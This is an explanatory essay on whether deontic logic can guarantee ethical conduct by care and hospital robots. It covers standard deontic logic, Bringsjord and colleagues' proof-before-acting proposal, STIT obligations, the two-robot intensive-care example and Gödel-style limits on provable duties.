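# Can deontic logic guarantee that a social robot acts ethically?

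## Deontic logic and the idea of safety by proof

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians use it to work out what follows from sentences such as "you must return the car by noon" or "visitors may stay until eight". The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding. European and Islamic scholars compared duty with necessity in the Middle Ages, and the philosopher Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926. The modern field dates from a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists morality, law, the rules of organisations and security systems among its practical subjects.

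Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. If this worked, the people around the robot would have a guarantee of its good conduct before it acted.

### Social robots and inherent safety

Bartneck and Forlizzi, cited in the review *Application of Social Robots in Healthcare*, define a social robot as an autonomous or semi-autonomous robot that interacts with humans by following the norms of behaviour those humans expect. Because norms are part of the definition, a robot that barges into bedrooms fails as a social robot, whereas a welding arm can do its job well without following any social norms.

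Social robots may be used in care homes, among other places. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, attribute the interest to demographic change and a persistent shortage of care workers. The robots' tasks, according to *Healthcare professionals’ experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care*, include helping with daily tasks, guiding physical exercises and giving emotional support. Many of these tasks bring the robot close to frail people at night, when few staff are around.

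To make a machine safe, engineers prefer to remove a hazard rather than merely contain it. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) calls this inherently safe design. For example, building a house from fireproof material removes the danger of fire, while using flammable material and keeping the temperature low only guards against it. Other safety practices deal with hazards that remain. Engineers design a bridge for twice the load it will carry, a dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep, and a ship carries lifeboats even though its hull has watertight compartments.

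The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take such measures in a fixed order. They must start with inherently safe design, eliminating hazards or, where that is impossible, minimising risks. They must then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally tell users about any risk that is left. The regulation also requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, which seems to cover badly written ethical rules as well as faulty braking routines.

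In *The Limits of Logic-Based Inherent Safety of Social Robots*, Bentzen (2017) extends the idea of inherent safety from materials to conduct. He uses "logic-based inherent safety" to mean that logic should guarantee that a robot acts in a certain way. On this view, the robot's own reasoning never leads to a harmful act, so no guard or emergency stop is needed to prevent one.

The comparison with fireproof material is not exact. A robot strong enough to lift a resident out of bed can still drop her, whatever formulas its controller contains. Logic might only prevent the robot from deciding to do harm. Bentzen's term raises the question of whether logic can do even that, and he answers that it should play only a limited part in a social robot's safety architecture. Judging his answer requires knowing what a deontic logic consists of and what a proof in it establishes.

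### The operators and rules of standard deontic logic

Most discussions start from one textbook system, standard deontic logic, or SDL. It takes over ordinary propositional logic, in which letters stand for whole sentences and the signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". To this it adds an operator O. The formula O(A) reads "it ought to be that A", or "it is obligatory that A". Two more operators are abbreviations:

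- P(A), "it is permitted that A", is short for ¬O(¬A). Something is permitted when there is no obligation to the contrary.
- F(A), "it is forbidden that A", is short for O(¬A). Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

Starting with O is a convention. One could instead start with P and define O(A) as ¬P(¬A), since the two formulas are equivalent in SDL. Either way, every sentence falls into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, forbidden, or neither, which logicians call optional.

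SDL has three axiom schemas. A schema is a pattern, and every formula that fits the pattern counts as an axiom.

1. All tautologies, that is, formulas that come out true whatever the truth of their parts, such as A ∨ ¬A.
2. O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)).
3. O(A) → ¬O(¬A).

Schema 2 lets obligations combine. Suppose it ought to be that if the robot enters bedroom 4, it knocks first, and it also ought to be that the robot enters bedroom 4. Then it ought to be that the robot knocks first. Schema 3 rules out conflicts by saying that if A is obligatory, not-A is not. If a care home's rules required the robot both to wake a resident at seven and to let him sleep, SDL could only treat them as contradictory.

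The logic has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives B from A and A → B. Necessitation turns theorems into obligations, so if A has a proof, then O(A) has one too. A proof here means a proof from the axioms alone, with no premises about the world.

Let A be "a resident has fallen". Even if A is true and the robot's sensors have recorded it, nobody can prove A from the axioms of logic, because they don't determine whether a resident has fallen. The rule therefore does not apply to A. Bringsjord and colleagues likewise warn that the rule does not let one pass freely from a sentence to the claim that it ought to be so. If the rule did apply to sensor readings, it would follow that every recorded fall ought to have happened.

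Necessitation does produce empty obligations, such as the obligation that the door be open or not open. In *Introduction*, an overview of the field, McNamara and Prakken note that von Wright rejected the rule for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a convenience that keeps SDL within a well-studied family of logics. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* offers a more forgiving reading, in which O(A) means that A follows from what the norms require. A logical truth follows from anything, so it also follows from the norms, and no robot could violate it.

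Together, the rules imply that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. If A → B is a theorem, necessitation gives O(A → B), and schema 2 with modus ponens turns that into O(A) → O(B). This derived rule leads to Ross's paradox, in which "you must post the letter" implies "you must post it or burn it".

In SDL, O(A) also doesn't specify who has the duty. It means only that a state of affairs ought to hold, such as a nurse being at the bedside. Bringsjord and colleagues chose a richer logic for their hospital robots for this reason. SDL is simpler and still the right place to learn what the operators mean.

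### Ideal worlds

Axioms and rules determine which formulas a logician or a program can derive. A semantics adds the conditions under which a formula is true. The usual semantics for SDL, which goes back to work by Saul Kripke and others in the late 1950s and early 1960s, uses possible worlds, each a complete way things might be.

Relative to any world w, some worlds are ideal, meaning that whatever ought to be the case at w is the case in them. The one condition, called seriality, is that every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it. The operators then work like quantifiers over the ideal worlds.

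- O(A) is true at w when A is true in every ideal world.
- P(A) is true at w when A is true in at least one ideal world.
- F(A) is true at w when A is true in none of them.

"Ideal" means only "in compliance with the norms in force at w", and the logic works with whatever norms people supply. If a code required robots to wake everyone at four in the morning, the worlds that complied with it would count as ideal, even though the people in them would be tired.

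The ideal worlds explain why each part of SDL holds. If O(A) and O(¬A) were both true at w, contrary to schema 3, then A and ¬A would both hold in every ideal world. Since there is at least one ideal world, it would contain a contradiction. Schema 2 holds because if B is true in every ideal world where A is true, and A is true in all of them, then B is true in all of them. Necessitation holds because a theorem is true in every world, including the ideal ones. We can also define the ideal worlds by ranking all worlds from better to worse and calling the best ones ideal. This version is useful for duties that arise once somebody has broken another duty, as in Chisholm's paradox.

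A model with two worlds shows two inferences that SDL does not allow. In world w a resident has fallen, and in world v nobody has. Let v be the only ideal world from the standpoint of both. At w, "a resident has fallen" is true, but "it ought to be that a resident has fallen" is false, because nobody has fallen in v. So A does not imply O(A). Also at w, "it ought to be that nobody has fallen" is true, but "nobody has fallen" is false, so O(A) does not imply A.

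Von Wright modelled the deontic operators on the logic of necessity and possibility, and much of the analogy holds. "Permitted" is to "obligatory" as "possible" is to "necessary". But whatever is necessarily true is true, whereas obligations can go unfulfilled, as when people break promises, nurses arrive late or robots drop things. McNamara and Prakken describe SDL as an existing logic of necessity in which the principle that the necessary is true was replaced by the principle that the obligatory is permitted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Mally's 1926 system implied that everything obligatory is true. This would make wrongdoing impossible, but Mally reluctantly accepted the result because it followed from premises that seemed faultless to him.

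Even the formula O(O(A) → A), roughly "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", is not a theorem of SDL, because a world can comply with the norms of world w and still violate its own norms. Logicians can add the formula as an extra axiom.

Proving "it ought to be that the robot calls a nurse" does not prove that the robot will call one. The robot also has to be built so that the formula controls its motors and telephone line, and the logic does not provide that connection.

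### True, following from premises, and provable by a machine

A robot never has a complete description of the world in its memory. It reasons from the ethical code that people have written for it, some general truths, and facts about its surroundings, which together we can call its theory. There is therefore a gap between what is true and what the robot can prove, and a small case shows that this gap has more than one part.

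A robot keeps watch at night in a care home, and Mr Lind sleeps in room 4. The robot's theory contains these sentences, with obvious abbreviations:

- empty → (fallen ∨ wandered): if the bed is empty, Mr Lind has fallen or has wandered off.
- fallen → O(nurse): if he has fallen, it ought to be that a nurse comes.
- wandered → O(nurse): if he has wandered off, it ought to be that a nurse comes.

A sensor under the mattress adds the sentence "empty" when nobody is in the bed.

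At three in the morning Mr Lind is on the floor, and the sensor is broken. A nurse ought to come, but this does not follow from the robot's theory. All three sentences are also true in a situation where Mr Lind is asleep in bed and no nurse has any reason to come, and a conclusion follows from premises only if it is true in every situation where the premises are true.

If the sensor works, the theory contains "empty", and it does follow that a nurse ought to come. The theory doesn't determine whether Mr Lind has fallen or wandered off, but the conclusion is the same in both cases.

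Whether the robot can prove O(nurse) depends on its program. Suppose the program can only apply modus ponens to sentences it already has. From "empty" it derives "fallen ∨ wandered", and then it stops, because it has neither "fallen" nor "wandered" on its own and cannot argue by cases. The proof does exist in SDL, because (fallen → O(nurse)) → ((wandered → O(nurse)) → ((fallen ∨ wandered) → O(nurse))) is a tautology and hence an axiom, and three uses of modus ponens then give O(nurse). A better program would find this proof at once, but it might not if it had a strict time limit and ten thousand other sentences to search.

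Logicians have exact words for these relations, and four of them will be needed.

**Soundness.** A logic is sound when its proofs never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A robot needs a sound logic and also a sound theory, meaning one that proves nothing false. If the mattress sensor jams and reports an empty bed while Mr Lind sleeps, the robot can reason correctly at every step and still wrongly conclude that a nurse ought to come. A false alarm does little harm, but a similar error about which patient is allergic to penicillin would do a great deal, and no improvement in the logic would prevent it.

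A logic is complete when it has a proof for everything that follows. McNamara and Prakken report that SDL is sound and complete for the ideal-world semantics, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas true in every world of every ideal-world model. This also covers reasoning from a finite list of premises, because one can combine the premises and conclusion into a single formula, "if all of these, then that". The program that could only chain conditionals was incomplete because it could not prove something that followed from its theory.

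A theory is **incomplete** when some sentence can be neither proved nor refuted from it. The night robot's theory with the broken sensor is incomplete because it proves neither that a nurse ought to come nor that there is no such obligation. Nearly every collection of facts and rules that people write down is incomplete in this way. For example, if the ethical code contains nothing about humming, the robot can derive neither that humming is permitted nor that it is prohibited. "Humming is permitted" is short for "there is no obligation not to hum", and the lack of a rule about humming does not prove that.

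The two uses of "complete" are easy to confuse, and an argument about robots that confuses them goes wrong. A logic is complete if whatever follows from a set of premises can be proved from them, whereas a theory is complete if its premises settle every question. A complete logic is compatible with an incomplete theory. SDL, for example, is a complete logic, but without premises it proves neither "Mr Lind has fallen" nor its negation, and it should prove neither. Similarly, Kurt Gödel proved the completeness of first-order logic and, soon afterwards, the incompleteness of formal theories of arithmetic, and the two results do not contradict each other.

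**Decidability.** A type of question is decidable when some algorithm answers every question of that type correctly in finite time. In standard deontic logic (SDL), whether a conclusion is derivable from a finite list of premises is decidable. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) show one way to answer such questions in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*. They translate SDL into a description logic, a formal language for representing structured knowledge, and give the result to Hyper, a theorem prover with a decision procedure for such logics. On a small example with two hospital robots, Hyper took about 2.6 seconds to confirm that one ethical code guaranteed the best outcome.

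A search that finishes in finite time can still take a long time, and a care-home robot will have many formulas to search. SDL's decidability also depends on its limited vocabulary. It cannot express "every resident" or "some medicine", and first-order logic, which can, is not decidable.

Decidability also concerns proofs, and a correct answer about proofs may not settle the moral question. On the night when the mattress sensor is broken, an algorithm can correctly establish in finite time that the robot's theory contains no proof that a nurse ought to come, even though Mr Lind is still on the floor.

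## The proposal that robots do only what they can prove permitted

Bringsjord and colleagues want a robot to prove that each meaningful action is permitted before taking it, and to wait if it can't. In 2006 they were writing about robots in settings such as hospitals and battlefields, where a mistake could kill. They asked how people could ensure that such robots behave ethically, and how people could know beforehand that they would, from reasons stated in plain English.

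### From an ethical code to a proof

People first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues do not favor any one ethical theory, and they would let a hospital combine several. It could, for example, set painkiller doses on utilitarian grounds but treat mercy killing as a matter of strict duty. The code also needs rules specific to where the robot works. For a hospital, ethicists who know the wards would have to classify each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

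Logicians then translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic. These formulas mention patients, medicines and moments in time, so the robot needs further formulas about how these things relate, for instance that if supper is later than lunch and lunch is later than breakfast, then supper is later than breakfast. It also needs facts about its surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. All of this goes into the robot's theory.

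Engineers encode the logic's axioms and rules of inference in a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. Before the robot acts, the prover tries to derive from the theory that the act is at least permissible. Many provers use resolution, a method whose proofs almost nobody can read. Bringsjord and colleagues want human overseers to be able to follow the robot's reasoning, so they insist on natural deduction, which works much as mathematicians do. A proof can suppose something, derive what follows, and then drop the supposition.

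If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults the overseers. They use an interactive reasoning system to work out whether the act is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. The system lets them query provers and build their own arguments on the answers. The slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006) give as the reason that "machines are such dim reasoners". Better provers would weaken that reason, but they would not remove the need to ask. The night robot with the broken mattress sensor, for example, lacks a premise that a better prover could not supply. Asking also takes too long when a patient has stopped breathing.

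The method aims at two conditions:

1. Robots take only permissible actions.
2. Robots perform all relevant actions that are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions.

Acting only on proofs of permission works well for condition 1, because if the robot's theory is sound, whatever it can prove permissible is permissible. But a robot that never moves also meets condition 1 wherever standing still is permissible, and condition 2 is meant to rule out such a robot. Condition 2 is harder to meet by proof, because the robot must also discover its obligations, and Bentzen objects that it can have obligations it cannot prove.

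### Why proof rather than tests

Bringsjord and colleagues describe two ways to establish that software deserves trust. People can observe how it performs on test cases, or they can look for a proof that it will behave as expected. A robot may pass every test and still fail on the next patient, because past successes never logically imply future ones. The conclusion of a valid proof, however, must be true if its premises are. They think it is plainly imprudent to deploy a robot without a proof if it has the power to end a life.

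They also prefer logic because ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from them, which suits a logician's tools, and because computer science grew out of logic and still relies on it. In his slides Bringsjord called logic "our only hope". In the paper they say, more cautiously, that they do not see another approach that would work, and that this does not show there is none.

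A proof makes its conclusion only as certain as its premises, and many of a hospital robot's premises come from sensors, floor plans and patient records, which people trust because they have usually been right. The method therefore still relies on induction, as testing does, to support its premises. This may be an improvement on testing, because people can list the premises and check them one by one, which they cannot do with all the situations a robot might meet.

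### Sees to it, and ought to see to it

To assign each duty to a particular robot, Bringsjord and colleagues turned to a logic by the philosopher John Horty. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, argued that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what ought to be the case about the agent's doings, and he gave the former an operator of its own. The logic has two operators that matter here:

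- Does(a, P): agent a sees to it that P.
- Ought(a, P): agent a ought to see to it that P.

Logicians call this family of systems STIT, for "sees to it that". A model represents a single moment of choice as a set of possible worlds. Each agent's options divide the worlds into groups, and choosing an option narrows the outcome to one group. The other agents' choices affect which world in that group comes about. Does(a, P) is true when P holds in every world of the group that a has chosen.

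Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, illustrate this with two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other in London. Each can keep left or keep right, which gives four worlds. If Jade keeps left, she sees to it that she is on the left, but she does not see to it that there is no collision, because Kai may keep right. The logic assumes that no agent can block another's options, so every combination of choices is possible.

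Horty defines obligation by ranking an agent's options, using a notion of dominance he adapted from decision theory. Roughly, one option dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever the other agents do. An agent ought to see to it that P when the agent's best options guarantee P. In the cycling example, British traffic law makes keeping left the best option for both riders, and they avoid a collision if both keep left.

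Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, axiomatized a simplified version of Horty's logic. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007) lists completeness and decidability among the results. Bringsjord and colleagues adopted Murakami's system under the name MADL, for "Murakami-axiomatized deontic logic". Decidability is useful for a robot, but Murakami also concluded that the logic does not differ essentially from SDL. MADL gives robots duties of their own, but its "ought" follows the same basic principles as SDL's, so it has the same paradoxes, including Ross's letter paradox.

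### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Bringsjord and colleagues set their 2006 example in a hospital in 2020. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should gradually come off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very expensive.

Each robot could do something terrible. R1 could end H1's life support without human authorisation to give her organs to five people on waiting lists (*term* in the formulas). R2 could hold back H2's medication to cut costs at a hospital that is short of money (*delay*). The two choices give four outcomes, which the paper ranks with plus signs, minus signs and exclamation marks.

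| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays the medication |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 leaves life support on** | (+!!), the best | (−), bad |
| **R1 ends life support** | (−!), very bad | (−!!), the worst |

In the logic, each cell becomes a conditional. The one for the best outcome is Does(R1, ¬term) ∧ Does(R2, ¬delay) → (+!!). The paper avoids numbers so as not to presuppose a utilitarian way of measuring outcomes.

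The overseers can choose among four ethical codes. Two of them are called O and O*, names unrelated to the operator O of SDL.

- **J**, a harsh utilitarian code for R1: Ought(R1, term).
- **J\***, which extends the harshness to R2: everything in J, and Ought(R2, delay).
- **O**, a common-sense code for R2: Ought(R2, ¬delay).
- **O\***, which extends the common sense to R1: everything in O, and Ought(R1, ¬term).

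The overseers then use the prover to check each code in turn, to see whether it can derive the best outcome (+!!) from that code and the rest of the theory. The prover can do this for O*, but not for J, J* or O.

### The premise that the robots comply

The codes contain only obligations, while the outcomes depend on what the robots do. Something has to connect them, and Bringsjord and colleagues add a premise for this purpose, which they call natural and key. It covers what they call stringent obligations:

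Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) → Does(R, P), for each robot R.

In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. They write that being obliged to see to it that you are obliged to make a meeting is a more severe duty than simply being obliged to arrive on time.

Lyon and van Berkel's semantics for Horty's logic does not allow that distinction. Whether Ought(R, P) is true depends only on which of R's options are best, and this is the same in every world of the moment. So if Ought(R, P) is true in one of these worlds, it is true in all of them, including the worlds of R's best options, which makes Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) true. The reverse also holds, because every agent has at least one best option. A doubled "ought" is therefore equivalent to a single one, and the premise means that the robots do whatever they ought to do.

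With that in hand, the proof for O* is short.

1. Suppose O* is in force.
2. Ought(R2, ¬delay), because O* includes O.
3. Ought(R1, ¬term), from O* itself.
4. Does(R2, ¬delay), from line 2 and the premise.
5. Does(R1, ¬term), from line 3 and the premise.
6. (+!!), from lines 4 and 5 and the conditional for the best outcome.

Without the premise, the proof cannot continue past line 3. The robots would have the right duties, but the proof would establish nothing about what happens to the patients.

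The same reasoning explains the other answers. Under J*, compliant robots bring about the worst outcome. Under J, R1 ends life support and the code doesn't restrict R2, so the result is very bad or worst. Under O, H2 gets her medication, but the code contains nothing about R1, which might leave life support on or end it. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome is possible only under O*. The queries prove slightly less, since the robots might still reach the best outcome by luck under O. O* is the only one of the four codes that guarantees it if the robots comply.

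The logic itself does not supply the premise that the robot will comply. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the proof of this premise to human overseers working with an interactive system. They remark that it has the same form as a well-known theorem about necessity, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, but the resemblance does not help to prove it. Lyon and van Berkel describe a situation in which Jade ought to keep left, is able to keep left, and keeps right, and their logic treats this as consistent. Similarly, R1 could be obliged and able to leave life support on, and still end it. Nothing in the logic excludes this, so compliance has to be added as an assumption. Murakami's 2007 retelling of the life-support example gives this assumption its own slide, headed "Key assumption also coded".

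In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) later reconstructed the example without the premise. They formalised it in SDL and added the assumption that the ranking of outcomes also holds in the ideal worlds. From O* it follows that life support ought to stay on and that the medication ought not to be late, and hence that the best outcome ought to come about. Their prover, Hyper, confirmed this, and they describe the result as showing that the best outcome "will come to pass" under O*. The test establishes only that it ought to, because SDL has no rule for inferring what will happen from what ought to happen.

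So the example helps people decide which code to install. This is useful because a gap like the one in O is easy to miss in a code with hundreds of rules. The example assumes that the robots will follow the code, which depends on their hardware and software.

The four queries also don't use the rule that a robot must prove an act permissible before doing it. The overseers pose the queries before the robots start work, and no robot checks its own acts. If the rule is applied to the same case, R1 can't prove under O that it may end life support, because the code contains nothing about R1. It would have to stop and ask, which protects H1 even though O failed the test for the best outcome. (The protection also depends on the life-support machine running while R1 waits, which is up to the engineers.) Under J, R1 ought to end life support, and in this logic an agent may do whatever it ought to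 do. The prover would find a proof of permission at once, and H1 would die even though R1 had followed the rule.

### Speed, and codes nobody can state

Bringsjord and colleagues end with three worries about their method. One is how a robot should act after people have broken their duties, which they illustrate with Chisholm's paradox. The other two are about speed and the limits of ethical codes.

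Proofs tend to take longer to find in a more expressive logic. The hospital example needs only simple formulas, but the researchers note that even the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being, needs more complex ones, because it refers to every robot, every human and every state of affairs that would injure that human. They still thought that provers were already fast enough, because they guessed that a robot's whole theory would contain no more than four million formulas and believed that provers could handle that many.

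Besides there being many formulas to check, each one can be hard to decide. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) examines the problem of deciding whether a "sees to it that" formula can be true. For a single agent the problem is NP-complete, like many scheduling problems. For several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the formula. Adding "ought" to the logic cannot make the problem easier. These results describe the worst case, and the formulas that come up on a ward may be much simpler, but a robot that needs a verdict before it moves could be stalled by a hard one.

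A decidable logic still needs a program that decides it. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. According to Lyon and van Berkel, that work did not ensure that a search for a proof would end, and it gave no explanation when a search failed. In 2024 they filled both gaps with a procedure that returns either a proof or a counter-model, a situation in which the formula is false. A robot could use it to check what its duties are, whether a planned act complies with them, and whether it can still fulfil them all. Lyon and van Berkel concede that such methods may not be the best choice when decisions have to be fast.

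The remaining worry, which has no technical remedy, is that people may be unable to formulate an ethical code for a robot. In that case, Bringsjord and colleagues write, their approach is "impotent". They recommend that engineers not build robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English. That would keep robots out of many settings, since clinicians handle some of their hardest cases by judgement and might be unable to write down the principle they followed.

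### Richer logics and the operating system

The group later developed a more expressive system, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It builds on the event calculus, a first-order formalism for describing how events change the world over time, and adds operators for what agents know, believe, desire and intend. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) explains that the calculus's "ought" takes a condition as well as an action, because the simple "ought" of SDL leads to contradictions. A duty to look after a patient can therefore specify who has it, when, and under what circumstances.

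The extra vocabulary lets the group formalise subtler ethical ideas. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists virtue ethics, *akrasia* (acting against one's own better judgement) and the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. However, a calculus built on first-order logic is not decidable, so it loses the advantage of Murakami's system. Govindarajulu and colleagues say that automating proofs in it requires new approaches, and they sketch an algorithm that would help with some of the work.

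A second line of work concerns where in a robot the ethical check should sit. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, worry about thieves and careless owners. If the check is one program among many, a terrorist group that steals a military robot can delete the check and keep the other programs. They compare such a check to a car's speed limiter, which many drivers can switch off without making the car harder to drive. They want an "ethical substrate" between the robot's higher-level programs and its sensors and motors, so that every plan has to pass through the substrate before it reaches the motors.

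They also argue that checking programs one at a time misses dangers that arise when the programs are combined, and they say their own 2006 method has this fault. In their example, a care robot has two modules. The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs. The information module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot also has general knowledge: taking care of this need means giving money, giving money requires having it, and the only other way to get it is to sell drugs, which is illegal. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes inspection on its own, but the theorem prover SNARK found the contradiction when it checked everything together.

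The criticism of the 2006 method seems a little harsh, since that method already required a proof for each action from the robot's whole theory. But the example makes a good case for checking again whenever somebody installs new software. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proposal also has a weakness that matters more now that so much software learns from data. It allows a module to work in any way, even by throwing darts at a wall, so long as the module comes with a list of what counts as obligatory, optional and forbidden for it and a description of its knowledge and abilities. The prover reasons about that description, so if the description is wrong, the robot may still sell drugs even when the proof is flawless.

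The group acknowledges that the system it was building at the time fell short of the proposal. The system has four layers. A fast, shallow layer screens each situation and passes the difficult ones to a second layer, which looks for similar decisions in the past. If that fails, the robot uses the third layer, the deontic cognitive event calculus. The fourth is a version of the calculus that can handle sentences such as "if Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived". But the robot consults these layers only when it believes that a situation is ethically charged, whereas the proposal requires every plan to pass through them. The group also had no access to the operating systems of medical or military robots. Somebody would also have to verify the substrate itself, and the group writes that very few people are trained to do this.

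The early promise of proofs that ordinary overseers can read has also been slow to come true. The RAIR Lab (2022), their laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, lists among its papers for that year "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs". The word "toward" suggests that such explanations were still being developed sixteen years after the original proposal. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu later wrote a position paper with two researchers from outside the laboratory. That paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), starts from a more basic dispute over whether machines that make ethically important decisions should have their own ethical reasoning at all.

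## Obligations a robot can fulfil but cannot prove

Bentzen shows that one programme for using logic to make ethical robots safe has what he calls a meta-logical limitation, meaning a limit on what a logic can prove. One can reconstruct a limitation of this kind for the method of Bringsjord and colleagues from a gap in a patient record and two theorems about formal proof. In each case, a robot does what it ought to do but cannot prove that it ought to do it.

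### A duty that depends on a missing fact

Mrs Holm, a care-home resident, is allergic to penicillin. The home's ethical code contains the rule allergic → O(¬give), which means that if she is allergic, it ought to be that the robot does not give her penicillin. When she moved in, somebody forgot to copy the allergy into her record, so the robot's theory contains neither "allergic" nor its negation. On Monday night the home has run out of penicillin, so the robot gives her none.

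The robot has fulfilled an obligation that it cannot derive, because everything in its theory is also true in a situation where Mrs Holm has no allergy and no rule forbids the drug. As with the broken mattress sensor, a complete logic or a faster prover would not supply the missing fact.

On Tuesday a new box of penicillin arrives, and the robot now needs a proof that it may give Mrs Holm the drug. Suppose the code permits this when a doctor has prescribed it and she is not allergic. A cautious robot cannot infer "not allergic" from an empty field, so it stops and asks. Many databases, however, treat whatever they do not list as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. A robot built on such a database would add "not allergic" to its theory, prove that it may give the drug, and harm her. Its logic would be sound, but its theory would contain a false premise. Engineers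 therefore have to choose between a robot that asks about every empty field and one that may take a clerk's omission to mean that a patient has no allergy.

Sensors cause the same problem as records. According to *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, even a robot with a perfect ethical reasoner would have to translate its low-level perceptions into morally relevant facts, and mistakes in that translation could make it act unethically. A camera produces pixels, and another program has to infer from them that Mrs Holm is in pain before the reasoner can apply any rule about pain.

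### Duties that depend on what the agent knows

One could object that the robot had no duty on Monday, since we would not blame a nurse who had no way of knowing about the allergy. Philosophers answer this by separating objective obligations, which depend on the facts, from subjective obligations, which depend on what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) gives each kind its own operator. It is meant for cases such as doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but do not know how, and whom we should therefore excuse.

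Under the objective "ought", which is Horty's, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best options guarantee. The subjective "ought" compares options across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. One option beats another if it never turns out worse in those situations but the other sometimes does. The agent subjectively ought to bring about whatever every unbeaten option guarantees in all those situations.

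Horty devised three puzzles that show why the difference matters. Somebody hides a coin, and the agent may bet on heads, bet on tails, or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for refraining.

| Reward for refraining | Objective duty | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | To bet | None either way |
| €10 | None to refrain | To refrain |
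| Nothing | To win | To bet, but not to win |

In the first puzzle, the best option is always to bet on the side the coin shows. The agent therefore knows that it objectively ought to bet, but it does not know on which side and could lose a safe €5. In the second, refraining is clearly the prudent choice, but it is not an objective duty because the correct bet pays just as well. In the third, the agent knows that it objectively ought to win but cannot knowingly do so. The subjective verdicts are closer to what a sensible adviser would recommend.

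A robot that has to choose between giving Mrs Holm penicillin and giving her a substitute is in a similar position. If the substitute works as well as penicillin, the robot subjectively ought to give the substitute, as in the second puzzle. If the substitute works only half as well, neither drug beats the other, so the robot has no subjective duty to prefer either.

In this logic, an agent always knows its subjective duties, so a robot that only had to fulfil those duties could never miss one for lack of a fact. That seems to be what Bringsjord and colleagues' method needs, but it does not give Mrs Holm's family the guarantee they want, that she will not get penicillin. Where the substitute is the weaker drug, the robot could give her penicillin without breaking any subjective duty.

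The logic also defines knowledge broadly. An agent "knows" whatever is true in every situation that it cannot tell apart from the actual one, so it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. If mathematical truths hold in every situation, it knows those too. No theorem prover has knowledge of this kind, and some duties can depend on mathematical truths that the prover cannot prove.

### Obligations tied to unprovable sentences

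Gödel published two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the first as the result that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem applies to systems whose axioms a program can recognise, and a robot's theory must be such a system for a program to use it.

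Gödel's proof assigns a number to every formula and every proof, so that formulas about numbers can double as formulas about proofs. Let T be a robot's theory, and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical formula that is true when T has a proof of A. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

G is true exactly when T has no proof of it. Suppose T proved G. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can carry out, so T would also prove Prov(G). But T would prove ¬Prov(G) from G, which is a contradiction. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

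To turn this into a duty, let a be the act of switching on the hall lamp. Suppose nothing in T concerns the lamp, and people add one rule to the robot's ethical code: O(a) ↔ G. This means the robot ought to switch on the lamp if and only if G is true.

1. G is true, so by the rule the robot ought to switch on the lamp.
2. T does not prove G. By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* traces to his 1929 dissertation, there is a model in which everything in T is true and G is false.
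3. Since nothing in T bears on the lamp, O(a) can be false in that model as well. The new rule then comes out true there, because both its sides are false.
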